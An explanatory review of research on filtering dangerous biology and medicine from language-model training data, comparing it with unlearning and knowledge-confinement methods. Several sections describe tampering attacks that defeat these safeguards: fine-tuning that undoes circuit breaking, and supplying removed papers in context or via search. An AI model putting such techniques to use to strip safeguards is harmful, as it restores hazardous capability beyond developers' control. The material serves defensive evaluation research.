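In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dangerous biology from a training collection, trained models on what was left, and tested what those models knew. Their main concern was open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and block answers, but it loses that control once other people have the weights. For safety, the researchers worked with proxy knowledge, specialist facts that are harmless in themselves but related to what someone planning a biological attack would need to know.

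### A filter in two stages

The first stage checks documents against a list of specialised terms. A language model extracted the terms from 15,231 research papers that experts had marked as relevant, and 6,178 terms remained after further checks. An ordinary program flags any document that contains at least two of them, which takes very little computation. About 92% of the 410 million documents in the main collection passed without being flagged.

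In the second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled examples, estimates the probability that each flagged document contains the unwanted knowledge. The filter removes a document if this estimate is above about 1%, so it also removes documents that, by that estimate, are probably harmless.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific material. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document from both parts. The "weak" filter did the same in the first part, but in the second it used the classifier and removed 5.0% of documents instead of 9.4%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the differences between them can't be due to a shortage of text.

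Building the filter and running both stages on the whole collection took only 0.83% as much computation as training one model. The weak filter took 0.61%.

### What the filtered models knew

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models also answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions. In a second version, the model had to rate each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options.

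| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first two tests. When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The researchers suspect that the models were partly using general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which a filter can't remove. The weakly filtered model's higher average on general tests comes mostly from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

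Even the unfiltered model in Deep Ignorance knew little biology. The researchers stopped training it once it scored above 50% on the full benchmark, and they tested only recall of facts. A frontier model has far more knowledge to remove, along with planning and problem-solving skills that those tests don't measure.

### Teaching the subject back

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens from papers like those the filter had removed. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still contained less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one.

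Deep Ignorance compares filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method, which means it tries to remove knowledge after training. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that harmful text produces scrambled activity inside it, while its response to harmless text stays the same. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice scores more than filtering did, but its effect disappeared after a small amount of fine-tuning on the biology papers.

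It also disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. The articles contained little about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The usual explanation for why unlearning fails is that it makes a fairly shallow change that steers the model away from a subject, and further training can reverse that change without teaching the subject again. Fine-tuning on the same articles didn't improve the filtered models' scores, because those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

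Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a similar difference when they tried to remove biology from small models trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, a common unlearning method, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model did, while models trained on filtered text needed 85 to 92 million.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that their 305-million-token attack was small. It took 17 hours on two processors, about 0.2% of the processor time needed to train the model. An attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They argue that good training text may be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. But the biology papers in those datasets came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so an attacker who accepted rougher text might spend far less.

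### When the missing text is in the context

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if somebody puts it in the context. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. An expert would know the answer without help, while a non-expert should find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered the questions both without and with the abstracts.

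The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from the research group that led the study, compares giving the models the abstracts to using a retrieval system that always finds the right passage. The filter had removed facts about one subject, but the models had still learned how to read from the rest of the training data, and they could apply that skill to any text.

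The factory's assistant uses the same ability when it answers questions from its manuals. If a filtered model's harness includes web search, the model can retrieve in seconds information that its developer spent days removing from the training data. A limit on what a model learns is therefore only as effective as the limit on what it can retrieve, at least for information that is easy to find.

It is less clear how much a filtered model with a search tool would help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly. This is a good answer for a single fact in one abstract, but a weaker one for an agent that reads hundreds of papers and combines what it finds, since few people could do that as quickly.

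The test's questions were designed to be easy for a model that had the abstract, so the results don't establish whether a filtered model could reconcile conflicting papers or detect a mistake in a method. Those tasks probably depend more on background knowledge. Even on the easy questions, the filtered models scored slightly lower than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI suggests this may be because the best answers draw on both the weights and the context.

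### Filtering combined with other controls

Filtering can still be useful if the operator also controls retrieval. EleutherAI suggests that a company could keep sensitive research in a separate database and let its model search that database only for trusted users. This restriction would achieve little without filtering, because the model could answer an untrusted user from its weights. If the model were filtered, the database would be the main source of the knowledge, and the company could decide who may use it and log each request.

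Neither the study nor EleutherAI tested such an arrangement. A user can paste in a paper or upload a file, and an agent with open web access can find the paper on its own, so the company would also have to screen pasted text, uploads and search results. That screening would make mistakes too.

Deep Ignorance provides evidence for combining filtering with circuit breaking. Models with both resisted answering the biology questions even when the prompt included the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the text comes from. The combination also did better than either method alone when the researchers added worked examples to the prompt or tampered with the model's internal activity.

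An attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts succeeded against every model. The fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the abstracts then supplied the facts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do both. A company that hosts the model can refuse to let users fine-tune it, so combining data filtering with circuit breaking should be more useful there, although O'Brien and colleagues designed this defense mainly for open-weight models.

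Deep Ignorance also tested training filtered models on false biology, in the hope that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Anthropic's filtering experiments

Anthropic published its own experiments the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part above guessing:

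(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

After filtering, Chen and colleagues' model kept about two thirds of its lead over guessing, and its scores on general knowledge, prose, code and science didn't fall significantly. The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* left models with half of their lead over guessing on multiple choice, and about a sixth when they rated each answer separately. The two studies used different models, questions and thresholds, so this comparison doesn't show which filter is better. Chen and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning the model or supplying it with text.

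Chen and colleagues' most useful result for people who build filters is that the method that did best in their tests made filtering worse on real training text. They compared six ways of recognising harmful documents, using examples written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, did best, slightly ahead of a much smaller model trained for the purpose. But when they added Sonnet as a second check on the training text, the resulting model knew slightly more about the harmful subjects than one trained without a filter, and the small model worked better alone. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, so a filter's accuracy on a test set may not predict what a model will learn.

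Companies disclose little about how they filter. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that large companies could filter this way, but "who knows if they do it". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves more tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

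### Filtering words and confining knowledge

A document may be harmless apart from one paragraph. An article about growing lettuce indoors, for example, may mention food poisoning in a single sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens so that the model could still learn from the rest of the document. They used all of medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

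Removing tokens from the training data reduced knowledge of biology less than removing documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. The effect of filtering also grew with the size of the model. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two medical exams.

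Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model has to know a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

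Shilov and colleagues instead used a method that lets the model learn the unwanted subject but confines that knowledge to a part the developer can delete. They reserved a small share of the network, including one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. When the model trained on a text labelled as biology, they updated only the reserved weights. When it trained on selected other texts, they switched off the reserved part so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

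This method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. In a test with stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left 144 million tokens of it unlabelled. The model learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from about 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled text mostly changed that part too. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover, as many as with the strictest filter. But training took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. The model also had only 254 million weights. Shilov and colleagues expect it to be as vulnerable as a filtered model to information supplied in the context.

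A related paper, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removes abilities from trained models by switching off particular attention heads. It aims to locate the abilities and doesn't claim to remove them reliably.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters out medical documents and also trains the model against them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that adjusts the weights to make the removed text less likely. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical articles each model then needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

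| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with reverse steps | 0.39 | 2.09 |

The reverse steps made the larger model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, but retraining it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what it had trained on. In a longer attack, the model also lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

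These numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which didn't fully restore the missing knowledge, but the experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by picking up their style and vocabulary, while answering a specific question requires knowing the fact. The models in the 2026 experiments were also much smaller. Rathi and Radford's figure of 7,000 describes how little medicine a model learned in training, and teaching it medicine afterwards takes far less effort than that figure suggests.

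### What filtering costs

A filter meant to catch nearly everything also removes a lot of harmless text. On test documents, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of those with proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any. That share was probably lower on the web. The word list alone removed 8.4% of the main collection, while the two-stage filter removed 0.9% when the classifier's threshold was raised from 1% to 50%. The classifier therefore scored about nine in ten of the flagged documents as more likely harmless than dangerous.

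This loss barely showed in the general tests, but they contain few specialist questions. The loss is mainly in neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that performance in chemistry and biology fell most when they filtered too aggressively, and in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments every method made the models worse at biology questions. A scientist developing a vaccine may need the same knowledge that a filter for dangerous biology removes.

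Shilov and colleagues' method would let a developer keep two versions of a model from one training run, a complete one for vetted researchers and one without the reserved part for everyone else. A filtered model with access to a restricted database would serve a similar purpose, but it may be less capable than the complete version, because some evidence suggests that models learn a subject less well from later fine-tuning than from seeing it throughout training. However, somebody could steal the complete version.

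Filters also miss some documents. A classifier trained mostly on research papers may not recognise the same information in a lecture or an exam, so O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite papers in those forms as extra training examples for the classifier. Missed documents may matter more as models grow, because larger models can learn more from a few examples.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it more effective for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anywhere. This is a reason to be cautious about Chen and colleagues' proposal to filter out papers on how AI systems might deceive people or sabotage their work. A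 model that hasn't read about a particular trick may be worse at it, but it could still learn to deceive from ordinary fiction and news.

Mistakes are hardest to correct in open-weight models. If a hosted model turns out to produce information it shouldn't, the company can block the subject the same day and replace the model later. The developer of an open-weight model can train and release a better version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it. They can also connect the model to any search tool, so before release the developer has to test it with the information left out of its training placed in its context.
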